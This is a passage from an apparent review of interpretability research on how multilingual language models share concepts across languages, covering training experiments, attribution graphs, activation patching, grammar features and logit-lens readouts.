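Other training experiments count more directly against the claim, because they produced both shared and separate representations from one architecture. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models on cloned languages. They gave every token in the English vocabulary a duplicate with a different number, and wrote each training text in one version or the other. The two "languages" have identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common, which makes them the easiest possible case for sharing. The models have 85 million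 parameters outside the token table, almost exactly as many as those of Harrasse and colleagues, and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens of books. Their perplexities (lower is better) were as follows.

| Training text | Perplexity, first clone | Perplexity, second clone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English, 1.2 billion tokens | 21.9 | – |
| Ordinary English, half as much | 25.3 | – |
| Ordinary English, a tenth as much | 48.4 | – |
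| Two clones, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Two clones, 90% and 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 |
| Ten clones, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 |

When the text was split equally between two clones, the model did slightly worse on each than a model trained only on that half (26.1 against 25.3, where lower is better), so learning one clone didn't help with the other at all. With a 90/10 split, it did far better on the rare clone than a model trained only on that 10% of the text (32.8 against 48.4). The vectors for twin tokens were also more similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.02 for the equal split.

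So a transformer can treat two copies of English as unrelated languages, depending on their proportions in the training text. But ten clones in equal parts did help each other (35.5 against 48.4). Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity doesn't have room for ten separate copies of English and has to reuse its circuits. Harrasse and colleagues' balanced five-language model may reuse circuits for the same reason, although real languages also share names and digits, which the clones don't.

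The effect of proportions is weaker for real languages. Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French, and again the rarer language did better than its share of the text alone would allow. But the model's internal vectors for a sentence and its translation were no more similar with an uneven split than with an equal one. On this evidence, imbalance can't explain much of the sharing between real languages.

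In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) identify two other properties of the text that matter. They trained small transformers, with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote the facts in sentence templates from two artificial languages that share no words except names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. They then tested whether a model that had read "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" only in the first language could complete the sentence in the second.

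All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Blum and colleagues divided the similarity of a model's internal vectors for the same fact in the two languages by the similarity of its vectors within one language. This ratio, their language unification score, had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages. The models that failed had gone through an early phase of training in which their vectors for sentences in the same language were similar, regardless of what the sentences were about.

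According to Blum and colleagues, a model separates its languages when knowing the language helps it guess the answer and when the language is easy to recognise. Spanish pages mention Spanish cities more often, for example, so knowing that a page is in Spanish helps the model early in training. When they added facts to the data so that every city and year was equally common in both languages, accuracy across languages improved, even though no fact appeared in both. Accuracy was lowest when the same number of added facts made the existing differences larger. To make the language harder to recognise, they had the model read single characters, which the two languages share, and accuracy rose. It fell when they put one language in capitals.

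This experiment is much simpler than learning concepts from general prose, because its languages are only sets of templates and its models recall single facts. But the result fits some of the rougher findings on real languages. Harrasse and colleagues found weaker circuits for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, even in the balanced model. Blum and colleagues would expect a unique script to slow sharing, because a single token is enough to identify the language. They also measured how much vocabulary each language shares with English in four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. More overlap went with more consistent factual answers (average correlation 0.69).

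### Neurons that become shared during training

Blum and colleagues followed their tiny models through training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, did the same with full-scale text. They used copies of BLOOM, an open family of multilingual models, saved during training at 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. They also trained their own 257-million-parameter model on 16 languages so that they could save it more often.

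They first tested how well a simple classifier could identify the language from the model's internal vector at one random token. After 1,000 training steps, the classifier did well at every layer of the smaller BLOOM model. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered fully towards the output. The language was thus easy to identify at every layer early in training, but later it was hardest to identify in the middle layers.

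Next they looked for neurons that track a concept. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" or "joy", they collected sentences that contain the concept and sentences that don't, and machine-translated them into the model's other languages. They scored every MLP neuron by how well its activity separates the two sets, and kept the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept and language. The overlap between two languages for a concept is the number of neurons on both lists divided by 500.

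This overlap grew during training, mostly before step 100,000, and reached about 83 neurons out of 500. Two random lists of 500 would have only two or three in common, since the model has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons. By the end of training, the overlap was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Languages with the same script tended to resemble each other more, but script can't be the whole cause, because Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu are related languages with four different scripts and had very similar neuron scores.

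Riemenschneider and Frank then set the 500 "earthquake" neurons found from Spanish sentences to their typical active values and had the model generate text without a prompt. At step 10,000 it mostly wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000 it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The neurons still encoded the concept but no longer the language, so the model defaulted to a language that was common in its training text. That default changed during training, and at step 300,000 Chinese was ahead of English. Neurons found from Swahili sentences never produced much Swahili. A concept can therefore be shared across languages without the model being able to express it equally well in each, much as Harrasse and colleagues found with Arabic.

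The proposed explanation is compression. A model has limited capacity, and keeping separate versions of "house", "casa" and "Haus" wastes it. Early in training there is space for all of them, but as the model learns more it runs short, and sharing one version across languages becomes more efficient.

The order of events fits this account, but also others. A model must learn what "casa" means before it can link it to "house", so sharing would arrive late even if space were unlimited. Riemenschneider and Frank didn't test the account directly by varying the space a model has. They do report the same trends in the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, which has about 13 times as much space as the smaller model. If shortage of space were the only cause, the larger model might be expected to share less or later. But they used fewer concepts and different checkpoints for the larger model, so comparing the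 two sets of curves can't settle the question.

BLOOM's training also conflicts somewhat with the results of Blum and colleagues, whose models had to unify their languages early or not at all. At first, BLOOM strongly marked which language a text was in, but it still came to share neurons across languages. The results may differ because facts about individual people behave differently from general concepts. Dozens of real languages, which borrow words and use the same names, may also give a model more opportunities to connect them later than two artificial languages do.

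### Models that never had to share

Compression can explain shared features only within a single model. If a model trained only on Finnish and another trained only on Thai developed matching features, the match would save neither model any space, so the cause would have to be something common to the languages themselves or to what people write about. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025), a three-page workshop paper, proposes a study to look for such matches but gives no results.

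They intend to use Goldfish, a set of small models with the same architecture, each trained on only one of 350 languages. They would train a sparse autoencoder on every layer of each model and feed all the models the same sentences in translation. A feature in the Finnish model and a feature in the Thai model match if they are active on the same sentences. An algorithm pairs the features one to one to maximize their total correlation, and the average correlation of the pairs is the score for the two languages.

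An algorithm that looks for the best pairing will find some correlation by chance, so the plan includes controls, such as shuffling the sentences of one language so that they no longer correspond. Zhou and Salhan expect to find features for punctuation, numerals and structural markers in every model, but matches between these would be weak evidence of shared meaning. Matches between features for "earthquake" or "joy" would be stronger evidence. The same question about convergence applies to separate vision and language models.

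### What each explanation predicts for larger models

These explanations lead to different predictions about model size. If compression causes sharing, a larger model trained on the same text should share fewer features across languages. Riemenschneider and Frank cite a 2020 observation by Dufter and Schütze that too many parameters can make a model less multilingual. But developers usually train larger models on more text. Under the rule that Harrasse and colleagues followed, a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times the text, and has more concepts to store as well as more space for them. The pressure to compress then rises or falls depending on whether the concepts or the space grow faster, so compression alone gives no firm prediction about sharing in commercial models.

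If sharing comes from the architecture, it should appear once a model has enough layers and then stay about the same. That fits the difference between 4 and 12 layers, but doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than a smaller model with 18 layers, as Anthropic reports. If the properties of the training text determine sharing, as Blum and colleagues argue, model size has no direct effect. Greater size could even reduce sharing, since larger models often have larger vocabularies, which can make languages easier to tell apart. On this view, Haiku would share more because of its training text.

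Of these hypotheses, the convergence hypothesis of Huh and colleagues most clearly predicts more sharing in larger models. Riemenschneider and Frank's results are also compatible with it, since a model becomes more capable as it trains for longer.

Schäfer and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of model size, training models with 11, 85 and 303 million parameters. An uneven split between cloned languages helped the smallest and largest models more than the middle one. Limited capacity could explain the result for the smallest model, but not for the largest. With English and French, the rarer language benefited nearly twice as much from the common one in the larger model.

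That goes against the simplest version of the compression explanation, though the benefit was measured in perplexity, which doesn't show how many features the languages share. A large model trained only on a small amount of French also has far too little text, so almost any additional text might help it more than it would help a small model. Harrasse and colleagues have released their code, so the most practical way to measure the effect of size on features may be to widen their 12-layer model and keep the training mixture the same.

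## Tracing and editing circuits across languages

Counting shared features doesn't show whether a model uses them to reach an answer. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, ending each prompt at an opening quotation mark so that the next word would be the answer. They traced the steps that led to "large" and its equivalents, then tried to change those steps one at a time.

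### How a graph links two features

Harrasse and colleagues, who also drew attribution graphs for their small models, calculate the strength of a link from a feature $n$ to a later feature $m$ roughly as follows:

$$a_{n \to m} = \sum_{s} f_n^{(s)}\, J_s\, g_m$$

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, and the vector $f_n^{(s)}$ is what feature $n$ adds to the model's activity at layer $s$. Feature $m$ responds to the direction $g_m$. The matrix $J_s$ describes how the added vector changes on its way to feature $m$, including any attention that moves it to another position. The link is strong when the vector arrives pointing along $g_m$.

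To calculate $J_s$, the researchers freeze the model's attention at the values it had on that prompt. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head computes how much to attend to each earlier position, then copies information from those positions. The graph can show the copying, but not how a feature affects which positions a head attends to. It also includes "error nodes", which represent the difference between the transcoder and the real model and have no interpretation.

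A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. Harrasse and colleagues keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, and the links that together account for 95% of the links' total effect. Lindsey and colleagues also group related features by hand, and fix the groups before running any edits so that the results can't influence the labels.

### From "small" to "large"

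In the French graph, "contraire" spans more than one token. Early features join the pieces and activate features for the idea of an opposite, which also respond in other languages. A group of early features on the word "petit" represents small size. In the middle layers, a group of antonym features becomes active at the opening quotation mark.

The antonym and size features together activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say large", which raises the probability of words for "large". A weaker group predicts only that the next word will be about size. Other features track the language. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document. These language features influence late features that select the French word. The English and Chinese graphs have the same overall structure.

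The model's task therefore has three parts: the operation (find the opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. If the model represents these separately, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with features recorded on other prompts.

| Change | Where they made it | Source of the new features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Final token, middle layers | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt |
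| "Small" to "hot" | The word for "small", early layers | English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the language of each prompt |
| One language to another | Final token, first few layers | Language features belonging to the other language | The same answer in the new language |

In the first two edits, the new features came from English, yet the French and Chinese answers changed in the right way and stayed in their own languages. This is much better evidence for shared circuits than overlap is. If the French and Chinese circuits had their own features for heat, adding the English ones should have had no effect or produced an English word.

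The synonym edit also changed the model's internal activity as the graph predicted. The "say large" features became weaker, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same. The second result is weaker evidence, because the editing method holds all activity before a chosen layer fixed. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this guarantees some agreement with the graph, and they treat the model's actual output as the most important check.

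### How far the example goes

Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The second number is lower partly because of pruning, since a feature just influential enough to be kept in the French graph may fall just below the threshold in the Chinese one. The difference also suggests that the three languages use the shared features in different proportions. Neither count is an estimate of how many features are shared in general, because the researchers had already put these 27 in multilingual groups.

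The edits had to be unnaturally strong. To turn antonyms into synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and set the synonym features to six times their activity on the English synonym prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer. Suppressing the antonym features alone probably would not produce a synonym, because the two groups of features don't point in opposite directions inside the model.

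For the question of sharing, it matters more that the answer changed at a similar strength in each language. In a separate English experiment on the capitals of US states, Lindsey and colleagues needed larger strengths when the inserted features represented a place that wasn't a state, and they suggest that such features fit the circuit less naturally. If English synonym features fitted the Chinese circuit badly, Chinese should have needed a larger strength than English. The high strengths therefore probably have a cause common to all three languages. One possibility is that the transcoder captures only part of what the model uses to represent "synonym".

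A more serious gap is in the step from "antonym" and "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues draw this link as a dotted line and call it a kind of counterexample to their method. So the graph leaves out the most interesting step in the circuit, though editing the antonym features does affect the answer.

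The example may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. They found the same kind of shared core in a few other simple prompts that had no tokens in common across languages. This establishes that shared circuits exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but finding out how common they are will require larger samples and models whose internals other researchers can inspect.

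### Removing grammar features from two open models

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammatical features, such as plural number, past tense and masculine gender. They used Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. Grammar is a harder test than "small" and "large" because languages divide it up differently. Turkish has no grammatical gender, and Finnish has far more cases than German.

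They began with sentences in 23 languages that linguists had already labelled for grammar. For each concept and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's middle-layer activity whether a sentence contains, say, a plural. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, estimated how much each autoencoder feature influenced each probe, and kept the 32 most influential.

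For the same concept, the lists for different languages had an intersection over union of up to 50%, which means about 21 of the 32 features in each list were shared. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Overlap was about the same in Llama as in Aya, so training mostly on English text doesn't seem to prevent a model from developing shared grammar.

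To test how much the probes depended on the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues set features to zero and reran the probes. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. Removing all of these from Llama cut the probes' performance to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages cut it to 64%.

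Part of this result follows from how they chose the features. They picked features for their influence on the probes and ranked the top quarter partly by that influence, so removing them was bound to do damage. The threshold of two languages is also low, since a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would pass it. But it is informative that features shared by many languages carried so much of the influence, because a model with a separate plural feature for each language would not have given this result.

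The autoencoder may have made sharing look somewhat greater than it is. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. When they replaced the Llama model's activity with the autoencoder's version, the model kept about 93% of its predictive performance in English and French, but 81% in Chinese. A dictionary trained on more Chinese might contain more features specific to Chinese.

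The probes also can't show what the model does when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while forcing a single feature to a high value at each step. Forcing a past-tense feature, for example, should put the translation of a present-tense sentence in the past tense. They then fed each finished translation back into the model without forcing any feature, and checked whether the probe's label had changed.

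Changing one feature was often enough to change the grammar, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, this rarely worked. The strength of the change needed tuning for each concept and language, and some settings made the model produce nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced the probes had little effect on the model's writing. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that recognising a grammatical concept and producing it may be partly different processes. This would fit a model that shares more of its mechanisms across languages for reading than for writing.

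### Attention heads that handle verb endings

Sparse autoencoders and pruned graphs don't show how a model's attention selects tokens, and subject-verb agreement depends on that. To write "she speaks", the model has to move the information that the subject is "she" to the position where it writes the verb ending. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same attention heads do this in different languages. It covered 29 languages and six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

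Of the 29 languages, 24 change the verb to match the subject in the cases tested. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't, and English does so only for "he", "she" and "it". The prompts are lines from a grammar table, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", translated into each language. The researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token, such as Spanish "meto" and "metes", which the model splits into "met" plus "o" and "met" plus "es".

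They used a method called activation patching. They ran the model on the prompt with "tú" (you) and saved the output of every attention head. Then they ran it on the prompt with "yo" (I), replaced one head's output with the saved one, and measured how far the prediction moved from "o" towards "es". If $\Delta$ is the model's score for "es" minus its score for "o", the effect of a head is:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{yo}}}{\Delta_{\text{tú}} - \Delta_{\text{yo}}}$$

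Suppose $\Delta$ is 6 with "tú" and −6 with "yo". If patching one head raises the "yo" value from −6 to −3, then $M$ is 3 / 12, or 0.25, so that head alone recovers a quarter of the difference. Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter in Spanish. The researchers measured the correlation between the maps for different languages in the same model.

The average correlation between languages that conjugate was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 for the change from "they" to "we" up to 0.69 for the change from "I" to "you". It was positive in every model family and wasn't confined to a few closely related languages. But the standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs shared much less than others. The correlations also ignore the sign of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Hungarian counts as a match.

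Chinese and Swedish verbs have no alternative ending to recover, so for comparisons with these languages, Gidi and colleagues measured how much a patch raised the score of the correct token by itself. By this measure, conjugating languages resembled each other much more than they resembled the four that don't conjugate. English fell in between. In all six models, its map moved closer to those of the conjugating languages when the subject was "he" or "she".

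Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether two languages need the same grammatical operation, which would explain English. A simpler possible explanation is that the maps for languages without conjugation are mostly noise. When the verb doesn't change, swapping "I" for "you" barely affects the correct answer, so a patch has little to restore. Two noisy maps correlate weakly even if the model uses the same heads for both languages. Either explanation would predict the low similarity among the four non-conjugating languages.

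The researchers also compared what the shared heads attend to. In conjugating languages, the important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the others. For heads that mattered in two conjugating languages, the attention patterns had a similarity of 0.93. But each pattern is only three numbers (the shares going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and the last is by far the largest. By cosine similarity, even the average patterns of the conjugating and non-conjugating groups score about 0.98, so 0.93 is weak evidence of a shared pattern.

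This study is also one of the few to test the claim about model size on circuits. Gidi and colleagues compared five sizes of BLOOM, three of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2. Similarity between languages rose with size in some families, but levelled off or hardly changed in others. Better performance in a language didn't reliably go with more sharing either. Similarity did generally increase during training in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, as Riemenschneider and Frank found for neurons in other BLOOM models. So for this piece of grammar, sharing increases more reliably with longer training than with greater size.

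The prompts are quite unlike ordinary writing, and a model might handle verb agreement differently in the middle of a story. The researchers kept only prompts that the model got right. They also left out the MLP layers, which may do much of the computation after attention has moved information about the subject.

### Moving a concept between translations

Patching can also move all of the model's activity at one position, rather than just individual heads or features. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether a model can represent a concept separately from its language. They gave Llama 2 7B, an older 32-layer Meta model, prompts with five single-word translations followed by a word to translate.

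The model had to translate "book" from German into Italian in one prompt and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the book prompt, inserted it at the same layer of the lemon prompt, and let the model finish. They did this at every layer with 200 pairs of prompts, and the result depended on the layer.

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
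|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had happened |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 onwards | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the model took the output language from one prompt and the concept from the other. By layer 12, the state at the last token encoded that the answer should be in Italian, but it did not encode which word to translate until around layer 16. The output language therefore reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the concept.

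This leaves two possibilities. The model may hold a concept that doesn't depend on language and express it in Italian at the end. Or it may hold a German version of "book" and have a separate procedure for turning German concepts into Italian ones. Dumas and colleagues tested this with an average. If the representation of a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum of a shared part and a language part, then averaging over $n$ languages gives:

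$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} \left(z_C + z_\ell\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} z_\ell$$

Averaging leaves the shared part $z_C$ unchanged and mixes only the language parts. If the model has no shared part, the average is a mixture of different language-specific concepts, which should be hard for the model to use.

They averaged the model's representation of "book" over prompts in several input languages and inserted it at the word to be translated in the lemon prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with "book" in Chinese. When they started later, it still answered "lemon", because it had already processed the original word. The model translated better with the averaged concept than with the ordinary one. The same results held in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The model could also write a definition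 of a concept from its average.

The improvement is the most persuasive part of the result. The model could do about as well as before by using only the language it handles best from the average, but that would not easily explain a gain. A plausible reason for the gain is that a single word is often ambiguous, and the other languages' words for the same concept remove the ambiguity.

These are mostly common words with direct equivalents, and translation nearly requires the model to separate meaning from language. The order in which the language and the concept reach the last position may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues, who studied how multilingual models recall facts, found the opposite order, with the concept arriving first.

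### Whether language or content comes first

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied this question of order using whole sentences. Their main model is Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but fail when the same sentence is in Kashmiri. The content is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the languages.

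They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, at a single layer, and only for the first word of the answer. This might help by supplying the content of the sentence, or by supplying something more general, such as "write in English". To tell these apart, they compared four kinds of copy:

- **Matched:** the state from the same sentence in the successful direction.
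- **Shuffled:** the state from a different sentence in the successful direction.
- **Mean:** the average state over all the successful sentences.
- **Mean difference:** the average difference between successful and failing states, added to the failing state instead of replacing it.

Only the matched copy contains anything about the sentence in question. If all four work equally well, the content isn't responsible.

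Qian and Scherrer first used six pairs in which the successful direction led to English and the failing one to another language, such as Chinese into English and Chinese into Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards. Patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, all four copies suddenly turned the output into English. The output was scored on a 100-point scale by how closely its character sequences matched those of the correct English translation. Compared with no patch, the matched and shuffled copies each improved the score by about 8 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16. So at this depth the last token carries a signal for English that is independent of the sentence's meaning.

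Content took effect one layer later. Qian and Scherrer tested this on pairs with the same target language, where a patch can't change the language and can only improve or spoil the translation. At layer 17, the matched copy raised the score by 1.8 points and the shuffled copy lowered it by 2.4, a gap of 4.2 points, compared with 0.4 at layer 16. The gain is small, but the state from the wrong sentence does harm, as expected if it contains that sentence's content.

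A multiple-choice reading test gave a larger effect at the same layer. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Accuracy with the matched copy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled copy stayed at about 26%, close to chance. But at the last token of such a prompt, the model is about to name an option, so the copy may have transferred an answer such as "B" rather than the meaning of the passage.

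Target languages other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24, and less completely than English did. Outputs switched in 44% of cases between Khmer and Chinese, but in only 8% between Ukrainian and Russian and 12% between Nynorsk and Swedish. The claim that the exact language is settled late is weaker for closely related languages, because for most sentences no patch at the last token determined the language.

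Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments with two larger models and found the same order.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English signal takes effect | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content takes effect | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Exact target language takes effect | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the change to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13, so the first two stages are harder to separate. The last row is the least certain of the three. It comes from the pairs of closely related languages, where few outputs switched in Gemma.

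The successful prompts asked for a translation into English, so the English signal could come from that instruction alone. Qian and Scherrer call it a default because it also appears when the target isn't English. They read the middle layers directly as word probabilities while the model translated from English into Nynorsk. Common English words rose from about 1% of the probability at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by the end. The default may be a little wider than English, since other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet behaved similarly as targets. That would fit the experiment with "book" and "lemon", in which Llama 2 settled on Italian by layer 12.

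Qian and Scherrer tried to produce the switch to English by editing features in a sparse autoencoder's description of the state. They removed the failing language's features, added the English ones, or did both. The output stayed at 0–5% English, the same as with no edit, while copying or shifting the whole state gave 76–97%. The feature edit failed even with 100 features, so choosing too few was not the cause.

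At layer 15, where the switch happens, the 50 most relevant features account for only 48% of the direction that produces it, compared with close to 80% two layers earlier and two layers later. The autoencoder is good by the usual standard, rebuilding the state with an error of 4–10%. In Gemma, at least, the English signal therefore seems to be a single direction that the autoencoder's features represent poorly at layer 15, and a count of shared features in these layers could miss it. The autoencoders for Qwen and Llama rebuilt the last token much less accurately, so Qian and Scherrer don't draw conclusions from them.

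This seems to conflict with the third edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where exchanging language features did change the language of the answer, but the experiments differ in many ways. Lindsey and colleagues worked in the first few layers, used a transcoder that spans the whole model, and held the edited features at their new values over a range of layers. Qian and Scherrer changed one layer once, in a prompt whose five worked examples also show the target language. Harrasse and colleagues could also shift the output language by editing features, but they used features in late layers and usually had to change several or search for the right strength.

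The evidence only partly supports the idea that a language model has a language-neutral core with language-specific ends, working out the content in the middle layers and adding the language afterwards. A state from a Hindi prompt can improve the translation of a Kashmiri one, so the content it contains doesn't depend on the source language, and the model mostly settles the exact output language late. But the middle layers also contain information about language. A bias towards English is already present when the content appears, and in the circuit for "small", features that represent the language are active alongside the shared ones from the first few layers.

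However, Qian and Scherrer patched the last token, where the model chooses its next word. Content that arrives there at layer 17 may have existed earlier at the positions of the source words. Dumas and colleagues inserted their averaged concept at the word itself, and the model could use it from any layer up to 15, which suggests that it does. The English signal may therefore come first only at the last token. Qian and Scherrer also patched the source words, but only in pairs where both prompts had the same source sentence, so there was no difference in content to transfer.

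## Reading the middle layers as words: is the shared space neutral, English or text?

The popular claim that multilingual models think in English comes from results like Qian and Scherrer's, in which English words appeared in the middle layers of a model writing Nynorsk. Researchers get these results with readout lenses, which translate a middle layer's activity into words from the model's vocabulary, and the way a lens works limits what its output can mean.

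### The logit lens

After its last layer, a model compares the residual stream with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $o_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, the probability it gives is, apart from a rescaling step:

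$$p_\ell(w) = \frac{e^{\,o_w \cdot h_\ell}}{\sum_v e^{\,o_v \cdot h_\ell}}$$

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries this on a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers examined, the top tokens are tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is neither in the prompt nor part of the answer, so it looks like an intermediate step.

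The lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary. Suppose the middle layers contain a language-neutral direction for large size. The lens would output the tokens whose output vectors lie nearest to it, and in a model trained mostly on English those are probably "large" and "big". The exponential then exaggerates the difference between scores. If the state scores 12 against "large" and 9 against "grand", the English word gets $e^3$, or about 20 times, the probability of the French one, so the readout can look 95% English even when the state is nearly as close to the French word.

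The vocabulary also favours English, because words in other languages more often split into several tokens. The lens scores one token at a time, so it can show such a word only as a fragment. The readout may also be in English for reasons unrelated to the concept. Qian and Scherrer found a signal for English that was independent of the sentence's meaning, and adding such a signal to a neutral concept would make English words rank higher.

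### Three positions on English

Lindsey and colleagues describe a disagreement in the research. Schut and colleagues (2025) present evidence that models favor English representations. The strongest form of this view implies that a model translates a French question into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back into French.

Wendler and colleagues (2024) take an intermediate position, in which the representations are multilingual but lie closest to English. According to *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), Wendler's team gave Llama 2 very simple tasks in other languages, such as repeating or translating a word. The middle-layer states were closer to the output vectors of English tokens than to those of the language the model was about to write. This was an important early result, but it came from one family of models and artificial prompts.

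Lindsey and colleagues themselves hold the third position, that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features, with English as the default output. Their evidence is that, in the attribution graphs for the opposite of "small", the multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct links to "large" or "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depend more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

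The features that respond to English quotation marks have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English answer. Instead, they suppress other features that would push the answer away from English. They most strongly suppress a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in others, especially English. So the model seems to answer in English unless something pushes it toward another language. This fits the finding of Harrasse and colleagues that English has fewer dedicated output features than other languages.

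The second and third positions largely overlap. The direct link from a feature to an output word depends on how well the feature's direction matches the word's output vector, which is also what the logit lens measures. So saying that a concept "lies nearer English" is largely the same observation as saying that it has "stronger links to English words". The third position adds the suppression by quotation marks, which a lens can't detect, though the evidence for it is a few graphs from one model.

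The first position makes a different prediction because it requires the model to depend on English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without any English, and it still shared features in its middle layers, which is evidence against the strong form of this position. A model trained mostly on English could still have come to depend on English.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues turn the question into one that also covers inputs other than languages. They borrow the name "semantic hub" from a theory of the brain, in which one region combines meanings from separate areas for sight, hearing and so on. Their hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings near each other, even if one is an English sentence and the other is Chinese, a sum, a picture or a sound. Let $h(x)$ be the middle-layer state for an input $x$, let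 $y$ be a matching input of another type, and let $u$ be an unrelated input of the same type as $y$. Then:

$$\text{sim}(h(x), h(y)) > \text{sim}(h(x), h(u))$$

The comparison with $u$ does the same job as the unrelated paragraphs in Anthropic's feature count.

The second part is that the dominant kind of training data "anchors" this space. If $w$ is the token that comes next in the input's own format and $w^*$ is its equivalent in the dominant format, the state should lie closer to $w^*$:

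$$o_{w^*} \cdot h(x) > o_w \cdot h(x)$$

This logit-lens comparison tests whether a model trained mostly on English, given a Chinese text, scores the English translation of the next word higher than the Chinese word itself.

Wu and colleagues tested the first part on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are mostly English; Baichuan-2, which is mostly Chinese; and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. In every model, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

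For the second part, they gave Llama 3 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation scored above chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English word scored higher than the Chinese word. The comparison covers only Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation. In the sentence 今天是开心的一天 ("today is a happy day"), only 今天 ("today") qualifies.

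They then used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences to estimate how much of the lens's probability belonged to each language. When the Llama models read Chinese text, English dominated their middle layers. Baichuan-2's middle layers, by contrast, were closer to Chinese even when it was reading English. The privileged language thus depends on the training text, not on anything special about English.

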